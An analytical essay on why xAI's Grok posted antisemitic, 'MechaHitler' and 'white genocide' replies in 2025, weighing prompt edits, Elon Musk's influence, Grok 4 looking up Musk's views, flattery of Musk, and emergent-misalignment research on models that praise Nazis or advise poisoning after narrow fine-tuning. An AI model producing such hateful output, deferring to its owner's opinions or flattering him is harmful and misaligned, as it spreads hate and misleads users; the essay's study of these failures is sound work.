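Instructions that came back at 11 p.m. on Monday can't explain what Grok posted before then. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an earlier reply to a user who asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing. Grok said it would be "detrimental", cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and recommended "needed reforms like Project 2025". *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) had covered the reply by Sunday 6 July.

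Grok's replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood also came at least a day before the faulty update. The Verge dates them to Saturday 5 July, while the copies that MobileSyrup (2025) embedded are dated 6 July. The difference may only reflect time zones.

| Pacific time | Event | Relation to the update |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 July | Grok writes about "Jewish executives" | At least a day before |
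| By 6 July | Grok calls electing more Democrats "detrimental" | At least a day before |
| 6 July, 4:01 p.m. | xAI publishes the rewritten prompt | 31 hours before |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | The update revives the old block | |
| Night of 7–8 July | Grok posts obscene replies in Polish | Within hours |
| 8 July, from about 8 a.m. | The Steinberg exchanges begin | 9 hours after |
| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot | 16 hours after |

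xAI's account therefore fails as an explanation of the whole episode. The company could fairly answer that it never offered one. It presented the statement as an account of "what happened on July 8th", and the weekend's replies were milder. In them Grok attributed its claims about Hollywood to critics, and it was answering a user who had asked whether a particular group was responsible. It did not praise Hitler or call for violence. Nor had it simply turned to the right. That same Saturday it blamed cuts by Trump and Musk for contributing to the deaths in the Texas floods, and added, "Facts over feelings".

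There is also direct evidence that something changed on Monday night. 80,000 Hours compared Grok's replies to Polish users on consecutive days. On Monday, Grok gave neutral facts about politics, even in response to provocative language. On Tuesday morning, it was posting obscenities about the politician Roman Giertych. 11 p.m. in California is 8 a.m. in Warsaw, so the timing roughly matches xAI's account. These are selected examples rather than a count, but the prompt published on Sunday would not explain why Grok's replies were still polite on Monday.

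So the weekend's replies probably had a separate cause. The rewritten prompt is the obvious candidate, and an outside test supports it for the partisan replies. The Decoder reports that The New York Times asked Grok political questions using versions of its prompt from different dates. In June, Grok had answered that right-wing political violence was more common. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though not on social issues such as abortion.

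But Grok wrote the Hollywood replies before xAI published that prompt. Staff may have started using the prompt a day or more before they copied it to GitHub. Or the cause may have been something xAI never published, such as whatever change produced the "significant" improvement Musk announced that Friday. eWeek notes that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic. By that weekend it was repeating a version of them, and xAI did not explain why in its statement.

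This also matters for 8 July, because the old instructions were added to a bot that had already begun to say such things. xAI could measure their effect by rerunning that day's threads with the May prompt and with the rewritten one, each with and without the old instructions. If the instructions led to praise of Hitler under both prompts, their accidental return was enough to cause it. If they did so only under the rewritten prompt, the deliberate rewrite was also a cause. The check xAI ran after its repairs can't distinguish between these possibilities if it used the prompt as it stood then, because staff had already removed the "politically incorrect" line as well as the old instructions.

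### Musk's remark that Grok was "too compliant"

Three days before the statement, on 9 July, Musk wrote on X that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". TechCrunch thought xAI's statement echoed this shorter explanation. Both accounts do trace the extremism to what users wrote and fault Grok for not resisting it.

The two accounts differ on why Grok didn't resist. Musk blamed eagerness to please, which models usually acquire in post-training and which is corrected with more training. In the 12 July account, Grok was following xAI's own instructions to reflect the tone of the thread, and the remedy was to delete them. Both accounts could be true if Musk was describing the symptom before his staff had found the cause. He later moved closer to the 12 July account. PC Gamer quotes a post in which he blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed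 people to manipulate Grok". A regression is a fault that appears when a software update breaks something that used to work.

Messing told Engadget that users do find ways to talk chatbots out of their safeguards, and that companies find it hard to prevent this completely. But he did not think manipulation explained all of the pro-Nazi replies, and it doesn't explain Johnston's example, in which Grok brought up the antisemitism unasked.

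Musk's 12 July complaint about "garbage" in the foundation model is harder to reconcile with the statement xAI issued at about the same time. If he was right, deleting eleven old lines removed what had triggered Grok's posts on 8 July but left the material they drew on in the model.

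## The case that Elon Musk steered Grok

xAI blamed an unnamed person for the May posts and a code update for the July ones. Many commentators suspected the company's owner, because in both months Grok had moved towards opinions that Musk was promoting at the time.

### An order or a direction

Musk may have ordered the change that caused the posts, or his staff may have acted on his public complaints about Grok's politics, whether or not he told them how. Proving that he ordered the change would take a witness or access to xAI's internal messages. Outsiders can check the second possibility much more easily, because Musk made his complaints on X and xAI published some of its prompts.

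Gizmodo guessed that "the owner" was behind the unauthorized edit in May, but admitted that it had no proof. The social commentator Mukhethwa Dzhugudzha was more certain. Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025) quotes him as saying that Grok was "doing exactly what Elon Musk told it to do". His evidence was Grok's remark that its creators had instructed it, but Grok may have made that up, and the remark doesn't mention Musk.

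More commentators held the weak form. Musk had said he would "shift Grok closer" to what he considered politically neutral, and Musk Watch treated the May episode as one of these promised corrections gone wrong. After the July episode, the economist Paul Krugman wrote in *The Road to MechaHitler* that Musk had tried to nudge Grok into being less "politically correct" and had got conspiracy theories. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, thought that Musk and his staff had "turned the dial further than they intended", according to *How Elon Musk’s rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale* (2025), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times.

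The closest thing to inside testimony comes from a former xAI employee quoted in the same report. The employee said that staff were "trying to force Grok toward a particular view" without enough safety testing, and were "probably under pressure from Elon" to do it quickly. The remark about pressure was an informed guess by someone who had left the company, and the report doesn't quote the person on any instruction from Musk.

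Other writers did not commit to either form of the case. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Renée DiResta said it was unclear who had made the May edit. She worried about AI systems that follow the "personal whims and political impulses of their owners", and wanted companies to disclose their prompts and any adjustments made in response to the news or an executive's decision. The American Prospect (2025) reported that experts thought Musk was "almost certainly" changing Grok's prompt, training it further on human ratings, or both, to make it more right-wing. This claim is about Grok's general direction, so it is compatible with either form.

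### Musk and South Africa in May

Musk had long been interested in the subject. Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with ‘white genocide’?* (2025) reports that he regularly accused South Africa's Black-led government of being anti-white, and repeated a claim that some politicians there were "actively promoting white genocide". He had also complained that the "legacy media" never mentioned it.

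On Tuesday 13 May, Musk shared another user's video of a South African road lined with white crosses. The user claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer, and Musk added, "So many crosses". People on X then asked Grok whether the claim was true. According to Gizmodo, Grok replied that the crosses were the Witkruis Monument, which commemorates murdered farmers of any race. Grok had publicly contradicted Musk on a subject he cared about, and someone edited its prompt at 3:15 the next morning.

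Grok's correction may have been partly wrong. On 21 May President Trump played South Africa's president a video of a road lined with white crosses. Musk had already shared the video at least twice, according to OPB (2025). DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the crosses to a demonstration in 2020. If this was the same footage, Grok was right to reject the claim but named the wrong place.

In one reply from the following day, Grok mentioned Musk approvingly, writing that courts and media often play down the racial side of farm attacks, "yet voices like Musk highlight ongoing concerns" (quoted in Axios, *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans*, 2025). A prompt edit intended to please Musk might have produced a reply like this. But once Grok was writing about South Africa for any reason, a search of X could easily have supplied his name.

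The edit came at 3:15 a.m. in California, an unusual hour for most of xAI's staff. Musk was in the Middle East with Trump, and it was early afternoon in Qatar. An account that tracks his jet showed it about to land in Doha around then. This is slight evidence at best, since it shows only that Musk was probably awake, and xAI's engineers often worked under great pressure, so some of them may have been awake too. 80,000 Hours quotes the cofounder Igor Babuschkin on the "maniacal sense of urgency" that Musk set there.

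A better argument for the strong form is that Musk had done something similar before. In 2023 a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl got 29 million views, while Musk's own post got 9 million. Musk flew back to Twitter's headquarters and demanded changes to the software that ranks posts, and users then saw a flood of his posts. Platformer first reported the story, and Gizmodo guessed that something like it had happened with Grok.

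Gizmodo also suggested a weaker version, that some xAI workers might have seen Grok correct Musk and decided to bias it in his favour. The evidence above fits this version equally well. An employee could have seen the video and the correction on X, and staff would have learned from the Super Bowl story what their boss expected.

Musk's behaviour afterwards is ambiguous. When he wanted Grok changed in June and July, he said so on X. In May he posted about South African politics and his character in the video game *Diablo*, but as DiResta noted, he did not acknowledge the off-topic replies. He may have known nothing about the edit or been embarrassed by it. By Thursday, Grok's output to Fortune (2025) included the claim that "figures like Musk and Trump" had amplified the genocide narrative. If Musk did order an edit to make Grok support his views, its effect had ended within about a day.

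### From "parroting legacy media" to the July prompt

The link between Musk's complaints and a change in Grok is much clearer for July. The sequence began on 17 June, when a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. According to The Independent, Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been "more frequent and deadly", citing the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso. Musk replied, "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media", and added, "Working on it."

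Grok's answer was correct. NPR notes that right-wing violence has been the more frequent and deadly kind since at least 2001. Hadas Gold reports in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok had not relied only on the press but had cited government sources, including the Department of Homeland Security. Xataka On's *'Major Fail'* reports that when another user asked Grok whether it accepted Musk's criticism, it wrote that it did not "fully agree" and that its analysis rested on academic and think-tank data.

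Within three days Musk had promised an update that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". He asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". At the end of June he said the new model, Grok 4, would come out just after 4 July. On 4 July he announced an improvement to the existing bot and told users, "You should notice a difference".

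Two days later xAI published the rewritten prompt, and two of its lines closely resemble what Musk had written in June.

| Musk in June | The prompt of 6 July |
|---|---|
| Grok is "parroting legacy media" | Assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" |
| Send facts that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" | Do "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if well substantiated |

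The two statements in the second pair even share a structure, first permitting offense and then adding a condition about truth. Whoever wrote the prompt was almost certainly working from Musk's complaints, whether they heard them from him or read them on X. The weak form of the case is therefore about as well supported for the published prompt as it could be without documents.

xAI blamed a different text for the posts of 8 July, the old block of instructions that a code update had revived. That block also reflected what Musk wanted. It told Grok to be "maximally based", and Musk had advertised Grok as the most "based" of the chatbots, as Platformer noted in May. So even if the revival was an accident, the wording was not. Someone at xAI had written those lines to give the bot the character its owner was selling.

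Musk came closest to publicly ordering a change in Grok's answers a few days after the July scandal. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this an "idiotic response", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), and promised to fix it by morning. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the bot's new answer was "low fertility rates". Musk often talks about falling birth rates.

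This is only one question, and a model can answer the same question differently on different days. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if a random change happened on Musk's deadline and matched his view. The exchange came after both scandals, so it isn't evidence that he gave an order before either. But it makes it hard to argue that he couldn't change a particular answer quickly, or that he would have hesitated to.

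### The New York Times test

The most systematic evidence is *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, an analysis The New York Times published in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, the reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They did this through Grok's API, using the system prompts xAI had published at different dates, and repeated the questions until they had thousands of answers.

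This is a good design because if the prompt changes while the questions and the model stay the same, a consistent change in the answers must come from the prompt. It also let the reporters approximate earlier versions of Grok that were no longer running.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions (at least 21), mainly those about government and the economy. The updates had moved answers to the left on about a third (around 14), mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData. At most a handful of answers were unchanged.

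Grok's answer about political violence changed soon after Musk complained. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say which side had been more violent "without neutral statistics". In June, Musk called the live bot's answer false. With the 6 July prompt, Grok named the left.

heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the Hitler posts shifted Grok's answers significantly to the left, and that the company reversed this within days. With the 8 July prompt, for example, Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". With the 11 July prompt, which told it not to blindly trust "secondary sources like the mainstream media", it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there were two.

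The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. eWeek notes that studies find most major chatbots lean left, so "neutral" is relative here. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that xAI's written instructions, and not only the trained model, were responsible for the rightward shift.

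Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, pointed out the limits of that control. "Elon wants to control it", he told the Times, but every day Grok still produced replies critical of Musk and his positions. A third of the answers moved left, which supports Kambhampati's point. A general instruction to distrust the media doesn't specify how a model should answer questions about abortion, and the people who wrote it may not have known which way those answers would move.

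For July, the test shows that xAI repeatedly used its published prompts to push Grok to the right, and that at least one answer changed in the way Musk had demanded. It doesn't explain the praise of Hitler, because the published prompts were only part of Grok's input on 8 July, and the test sent survey questions through the API without a surrounding thread full of neo-Nazis.

The test does not help identify who ordered the May edit. xAI began publishing prompts on 16 May, after the edit had been removed, and never released the edited text. Even with that text, the reporters could have learned only what the edit did to Grok's answers, because a prompt has the same effect whether Musk dictated it or an employee wrote it without instruction.

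eWeek makes a further claim that would strengthen the case considerably. It says that a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's own posts on X. That is doubtful. eWeek's article also says that xAI blamed a rogue employee for the July meltdown, which was its explanation for May. And when Willison got Grok 4 to print its system prompt that month, he found no line about Musk's opinions.

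### Whether the July posts served Musk

The main objection to the strong form of this case is that Musk had nothing to gain from a bot that praised Hitler. James Medlock, one of two commentators who argued about this on X in July, wrote that the episode looked like "succeeding at alignment, given Elon's posts". Alignment is the effort to make an AI system do what its makers want. He thought the episode was embarrassing only because it was an "unvarnished reflection" of what Musk thought.

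Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, called this view "over-cynical". He did not think Musk intended Grok to proclaim itself MechaHitler or stood to gain from it. He argued that the episode discredited the campaign against "woke" AI and alienated powerful people. He also pointed out that X had immediately stopped the bot from posting.

The posts did real damage. Poland pressed the European Commission to investigate. X was trying to win advertisers back at the time, and one advertiser told the Financial Times that this was the "worst" moderation incident since brands pulled their spending from YouTube in 2017. The posts came a day before Musk launched Grok 4. Grok had also written obscene posts about Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, who resigned the next morning, though 80,000 Hours found no direct evidence connecting the posts to her resignation.

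Yudkowsky's last point is weaker. By xAI's account, staff noticed the bad replies in the morning but didn't disable the bot until after three in the afternoon. Musk didn't seem horrified either. According to 80,000 Hours, he joined users who were joking about the return of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that trolls had taught to post racist messages in 2016. But joking about the replies afterwards doesn't show that he planned them.

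Medlock's claim also fits only some of the posts. Musk's complaints in June were about political violence and the press, and he asked for facts that were "true". Neither the complaints nor the request explains why Grok insulted both sides of Polish politics or described the rape of a political commentator.

Yudkowsky and Medlock were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky denied that Musk wanted this output, and he was very probably right, which counts heavily against the idea that Musk ordered the July posts. Medlock's point was about where the content came from, and a version of it is still plausible, because a company that pushes a model towards its owner's opinions can cause output the owner never wanted. Grimmelmann's remark about the dial describes the same thing.

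Krugman went further and argued that this result was unavoidable. He reasoned that chatbots summarize expert opinion fairly well and Musk counts much of that opinion as political correctness, so "the only way to move Grok right" was to get it to believe conspiracy theories. The Times test is evidence against this. The 11 July prompt moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, and Grok did not resume praising Hitler, as it had on 8 July, although some of those answers may have been wrong.

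The objection is weaker for the May incident. Musk might well have wanted Grok to take the claim of "white genocide" more seriously when people asked about South Africa, even though nobody would want it in an answer about HBO. A clumsily written instruction to do so could have produced what users saw, whether Musk ordered it or an employee added it to give him what he wanted.

### Influence without an order

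Within a day or so of Grok 4's release on 9 July, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views". According to Gizmodo, it consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, and answered "Israel". Howard found that less sensitive subjects did not trigger the search.

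Willison got the same result on his first attempt. Grok 4 wrote in its visible reasoning summary that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", then searched X for his posts on the subject. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a more explicit line from another user's session: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

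Willison doubted the obvious explanation, that a hidden instruction told Grok to turn to Musk. Grok's system prompt allowed it to reveal its instructions to anyone who asked, and it readily printed them. Neither that text nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that Grok turned to Musk when someone asked for its opinion because it identified xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

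Willison found support for his explanation when he asked Grok whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support. Grok ran several general searches, none of them for Musk's views, and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments. The subject was the same, so the search for Musk's views seems to have depended on Grok being asked for its own. The behaviour also varied from run to run. Willison saw a report of one run in which Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

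xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but, knowing it was "Grok 4 by xAI", searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. The Decoder reports that the company did not consider it right for a truth-seeking AI to refer to Musk's views.

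The prompt does not rule out that training caused the behavior. xAI's staff may have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, either deliberately or because those answers looked right to them, and the model's stated reasoning might not reveal this. Still, Willison's tests and xAI's explanation agree, and together they make it plausible that a model can defer to its owner without being told to, as long as it has information about who owns it and a way to find his views.

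Grok's searches for Musk's views can't have been the main cause of either scandal. They might tilt an answer about South Africa, but they wouldn't bring South Africa into an answer about baseball, and Musk's posts are an unlikely source for praise of Hitler. The searches may be relevant to the reply in which Grok wrote about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explained that reply differently, saying he would "bet money" that the system prompt had at some point told Grok to respond as Musk would, to pull it away from the usual friendly, left-leaning manner of chatbots. Such an instruction would be a way for Grok's owner to steer it, but none has turned up in the prompts xAI published.

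In November 2025 Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, rating him fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James and placing him among the greatest minds in history. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated the bot into saying "absurdly positive things about me". He had explained the July incident similarly, calling Grok "too compliant". His explanation for the praise could be true, since Musk had no motive to order praise that made him look ridiculous, and users had an obvious reason to test how far the flattery would go.

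Manipulation explains why Grok gave absurd answers, but not why those answers favoured Musk. If Grok was only following leading questions, it should have ranked another executive above LeBron James just as readily. Asking the same questions with another name in place of Musk's would test this. If only Musk came out ahead, the users' questions exposed a preference that was already in the model or its instructions.

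Musk could also influence Grok indirectly, through X users and xAI employees. Users complained to him about replies they considered too "woke", and he answered some of them personally, so a complaint on X could become a priority at xAI within hours. He also asked his followers for training material. His employees could read his posts and guess what he wanted, as the one who made the February edit apparently did when he "thought it would help". 80,000 Hours concluded that at xAI the working definition of truth had become "something like 'Elon approved'". In a company like that, an employee could have made the May edit because they thought Musk wanted it, without being told to.

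## The case that Grok drifted beyond what anyone asked for

According to the drift view, people at xAI wanted a less "woke" bot, and Grok's posts went further than they had asked. Musk's complaints and his staff's edits would explain why Grok moved to the right. But there is no sign that anyone at the company asked for praise of Hitler, so the praise must have come from the model's training or from the text it was processing.

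Goedecke's *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard to give LLMs the right personality* compares the July posts with a mistake OpenAI made in April 2025. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to make users feel good, and accidentally released a version that agreed even with people who believed they could fly. Goedecke argues that both companies got what they wanted, but far too much of it.

Less of Grok's behavior in May needs drift as an explanation. Goedecke thought an employee had probably told Grok to believe in white genocide and to bring it up, without realizing that it would do so in answers about other things. In July, Grok's posts went much further beyond its instructions than they had in May.

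### A change in training

Messing doubted that one prompt line, which didn't mention Nazis, could undo the safeguards he would expect in a chatbot. He told Engadget that a more likely cause was a new approach to training, or a different setup for pretraining or post-training.

Messing's argument has two weak points. He was judging the published "politically incorrect" line before xAI disclosed the older, blunter instructions that it blamed for the posts. He also assumed that xAI had trained Grok as carefully as he would have. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* reports that in informal tests Grok was much less restrained than its competitors. If Grok's safeguards were already weak, a prompt could have done more damage than Messing expected.

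Engadget's reporter suggested another explanation, that X's users had become more hateful under Musk and had spoiled Grok's pretraining data. Messing thought this was possible but said nobody could tell without seeing the data. A gradual change in the data also wouldn't explain why Grok got so much worse after a single update.

Almost any large model has probably been trained on some extremist text. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) used language models to screen 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of training text. A second automated check flagged 217 to 280 of them as extremist, depending on the screening model, or a little over one in a thousand. Mattheis, who specializes in extremist speech, read 30 of the flagged documents and classed 10 as extremist and six as hate speech. *Beyond the pale* estimates that the full collection probably contains hundreds of thousands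 of such documents. Most general-purpose models are trained on the same web sources, so this material can explain how Grok could produce neo-Nazi language, but not why it did so when other chatbots didn't.

An OpenAI researcher who posts on X as roon thought xAI must have pushed its model very hard. In his experience, it is difficult to make a chatbot trained on human ratings even "centrist", let alone reactionary. He thought this was because the usual assistant character resembles authoritative writing on the internet, such as Wikipedia and news articles, which he considered left-liberal.

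The journalist Joe Weisenthal asked roon why a company couldn't just add a hidden instruction to answer from the political right. He replied that it could, but the model would become "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions", because the instruction would conflict with habits of style, worldview and taboo that a prompt can't easily remove. He thought the proper method was careful post-training, starting with thousands of examples of tasteful answers to touchy questions.

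Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used a system prompt to tell OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to be an economist who emphasizes market efficiency. The model's tone changed a lot, but its underlying politics changed less coherently. Grok was inconsistent in a similar way in July 2025. It attacked the Democrats and, the same weekend, blamed Trump's cuts for flood deaths. In the New York Times test, the new prompts moved some of its answers to the left.

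Inconsistent politics are very different from praise of Hitler, and any chatbot can play a Republican for a few minutes without praising him. If roon was right about prompts, xAI's staff had a reason to try training instead, but that doesn't show that they did.

A little is known about what xAI wanted from Grok's training. According to a Business Insider investigation cited by Snoswell, xAI told its "AI tutors", the people who review Grok's answers, to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also told them that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and shouldn't claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't.

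Replies to Musk's June request for "divisive facts" are another possible source of training material. Tufekci reports in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown* that his followers replied with claims about vaccines and climate change, along with conspiracy theories about Jewish schemes to replace white people with immigrants. A model trained on those replies might well have written what Grok wrote about Jews. But Snoswell notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used them or, if it did, how it checked them.

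### Emergent misalignment

Goedecke argues that a push to the right might go too far because it is hard to produce a model that is only slightly right-wing. He imagines a "personality space" that contains all the characters in the text a model was trained on. Post-training selects a region of this space, and the system prompt narrows it further. Engineers can't choose which traits lie close together, so training a model towards one trait may also give it others nearby.

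The best evidence for such side effects comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues discovered it in early 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure.

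The researchers then asked the models about other things. One model, asked for philosophical thoughts, wrote that AIs should enslave humans. When a user said she was tired of her husband, a model suggested baking him muffins containing antifreeze. Some answers praised the Nazis. The models gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o almost never gave such answers without the extra training.

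The lower figure is the better guide. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked the eight questions in the smaller set after seeing the answers, because those answers were interesting.

The model trained on insecure code still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so it had not simply lost its restraint. It also gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models that Betley's team had trained to stop refusing dangerous requests. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and the neo-Nazi code 1488, and these models also began to give malicious advice.

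In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable pattern. Of about 2.1 million features, they picked out 1,000 that had become more active after training on bad answers. They then turned these up one at a time in the original model to see which made it misbehave, and narrowed them down to ten.

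The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". It also responded to prompts that try to get round a chatbot's rules by giving the chatbot a character to play. Turning the feature up made normal GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and turning it down made the badly trained models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens a toxic one because it makes such answers more likely, so the model also starts to show that character's other behaviour.

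This at least superficially resembles what happened to Grok. "MechaHitler" is a comically evil character, and several of the ten features involved sarcasm or satire. xAI encouraged that style by promising a bot with "a dash of rebellion". A sarcastic, rebellious character may be closer to a toxic one than a bland assistant is. No outsider has been able to examine Grok's internals to check.

Later work has both supported and complicated the persona explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. In one model, turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% at most from training on bad advice.

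The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on the same content did after the researchers had a language model rewrite it as questions and answers.

If Grok is similar, training on the raw text of the posts that Musk's followers sent in was unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. The risk would have been greater if xAI had used a model to turn the posts into sample conversations, a common way to prepare post-training data.

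*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) disputes the view that a toxic character takes over. In its experiment, three normal models played eight toxic characters and filled in a questionnaire about moral values. None of the characters gave the same pattern of answers as the models trained on insecure code. The paper concludes that the assistant character had collapsed and that no toxic character had replaced it. If that is right, the comparison with MechaHitler is less persuasive.

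The effect is also less common than the first experiments suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, so a large commercial model like Grok may be more susceptible than most. Misalignment usually appeared after the model had largely learned its task. In five of the seven cases they found, stopping the training early would have prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

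### What xAI would have had to do

Graham and his colleagues ran an experiment that is much closer to the Grok case, since insecure code has little to do with making a chatbot less "woke". They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers, written in dry academic prose without slurs or conspiracy theories. The model then gave more right-wing answers about criminal justice, the environment and even holidays.

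When the researchers asked it open questions of the form "What do you think about" a particular group, 28% of the sampled answers contained extreme material. None of the original model's answers did. They trained another version on 62 right-leaning business and finance questions, then asked it about the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a notorious antisemitic forgery. This version answered that the text "hit a nerve", and that much of what people call antisemitic is only criticism of powerful Jews.

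So moderate right-wing training material can lead a model to defend antisemitism even when the data contains no antisemitism. Similarly, training on left-leaning economics answers produced a model that was open to political violence. But the effect was weaker under more realistic conditions. When the researchers mixed the right-leaning examples with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the model's politics shifted significantly in only two of ten areas. Companies generally use far more varied data than that in post-training.

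This could explain the July posts only if xAI trained Grok on a batch of slanted or bad answers and installed the result in the X bot before July 8. The batch would also have had to make up enough of the training data to change the model's character. Wang and colleagues saw such a change only when at least a quarter of the data was bad for health advice, and three-quarters for code, although they warn that smaller amounts might also do harm.

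No such training has come to light. The instructions to tutors and Musk's request for facts show what the company wanted and where it might have looked for material, but not what it did with either. xAI says the July problem was independent of the underlying model. Tufekci mentions emergent misalignment in her article about Grok, but as an example of a wider problem with chatbots. She attributes the posts to the model's training data and the new prompt.

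Neither normal behaviour in the private app nor a quick recovery would rule out bad training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports models that seemed fine in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training. Wang and colleagues almost completely repaired a misaligned model with about 120 examples of secure code.

The content of the posts is a better reason for doubt. The models in Betley's experiments were hostile to people in general and gave dangerous advice to users who hadn't provoked them. The known Grok posts were mostly about Jews and public figures, often in reply to people trying to get a reaction. A general shift towards malice should have produced dangerous advice as well. The shift that Graham and his colleagues describe fits better because it was political from the start.

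### Feedback from context

A model can also drift without any change to its weights. It computes each word from all the text before it, including its own reply so far. Once a reply has begun in the voice of a neo-Nazi, words that suit that voice become more likely. The same happens over a conversation. Once Grok had named Hitler in a thread, defending that answer was a more natural continuation than refusing.

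Examples in a model's input can be enough to mislead it, though the effect is usually weaker than that of training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which models that had only read examples of bad medical or security advice gave misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time. Examples of insecure code had no effect.

Graham and his colleagues put five of their economics examples in GPT-4.1's prompt. This changed its answers on economics almost as much as training did, but changed its answers on other subjects much less. Context may therefore have the most effect on the subject already under discussion. Many of the 8 July threads were about Jewish surnames, a subject close to the bot's antisemitic posts.

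Grok also copies its users' tone under ordinary conditions. *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of conversations with the X bot, includes one with a user who asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water and then abused the bot with an obscenity and a slur. Grok's reply began "Yo, chill fam" and was full of swearing, but its explanation of how heat affects muscle was factual. On 8 July Grok also adopted users' claims, which a habit of matching their tone doesn't fully explain.

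Feedback can last longer than a single thread because Grok's later searches can return its own public posts. In the clearest case, Grok 4 searched for its own surname, found the "MechaHitler" meme about its predecessor, and treated the joke as fact.

Nobody at xAI would have wanted that answer. The company's explanation involves only a question the model couldn't answer from its own information, a search tool and a recent scandal, with no political instruction or special training. According to Willison (2025), xAI responded by adding to the prompt that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and that the model should avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

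The surname case is better evidence that the loop exists than that it caused the scandal. Repeating a nickname from a search result is a much smaller error than recommending Hitler. The loop could have made the posts of 8 July spread and get worse during the day, but it can't account for the first of them, because it needs something to start it.

Goedecke worries that the loop will also operate through training, as news reports about Grok's offensive posts end up in the text that later models learn from and strengthen the association between "Grok" and "MechaHitler". He doubts that xAI could filter out all of this material, because it would miss subtle references and the model could still search for whatever had been removed. He wrote that at some point "they might have to change the name".

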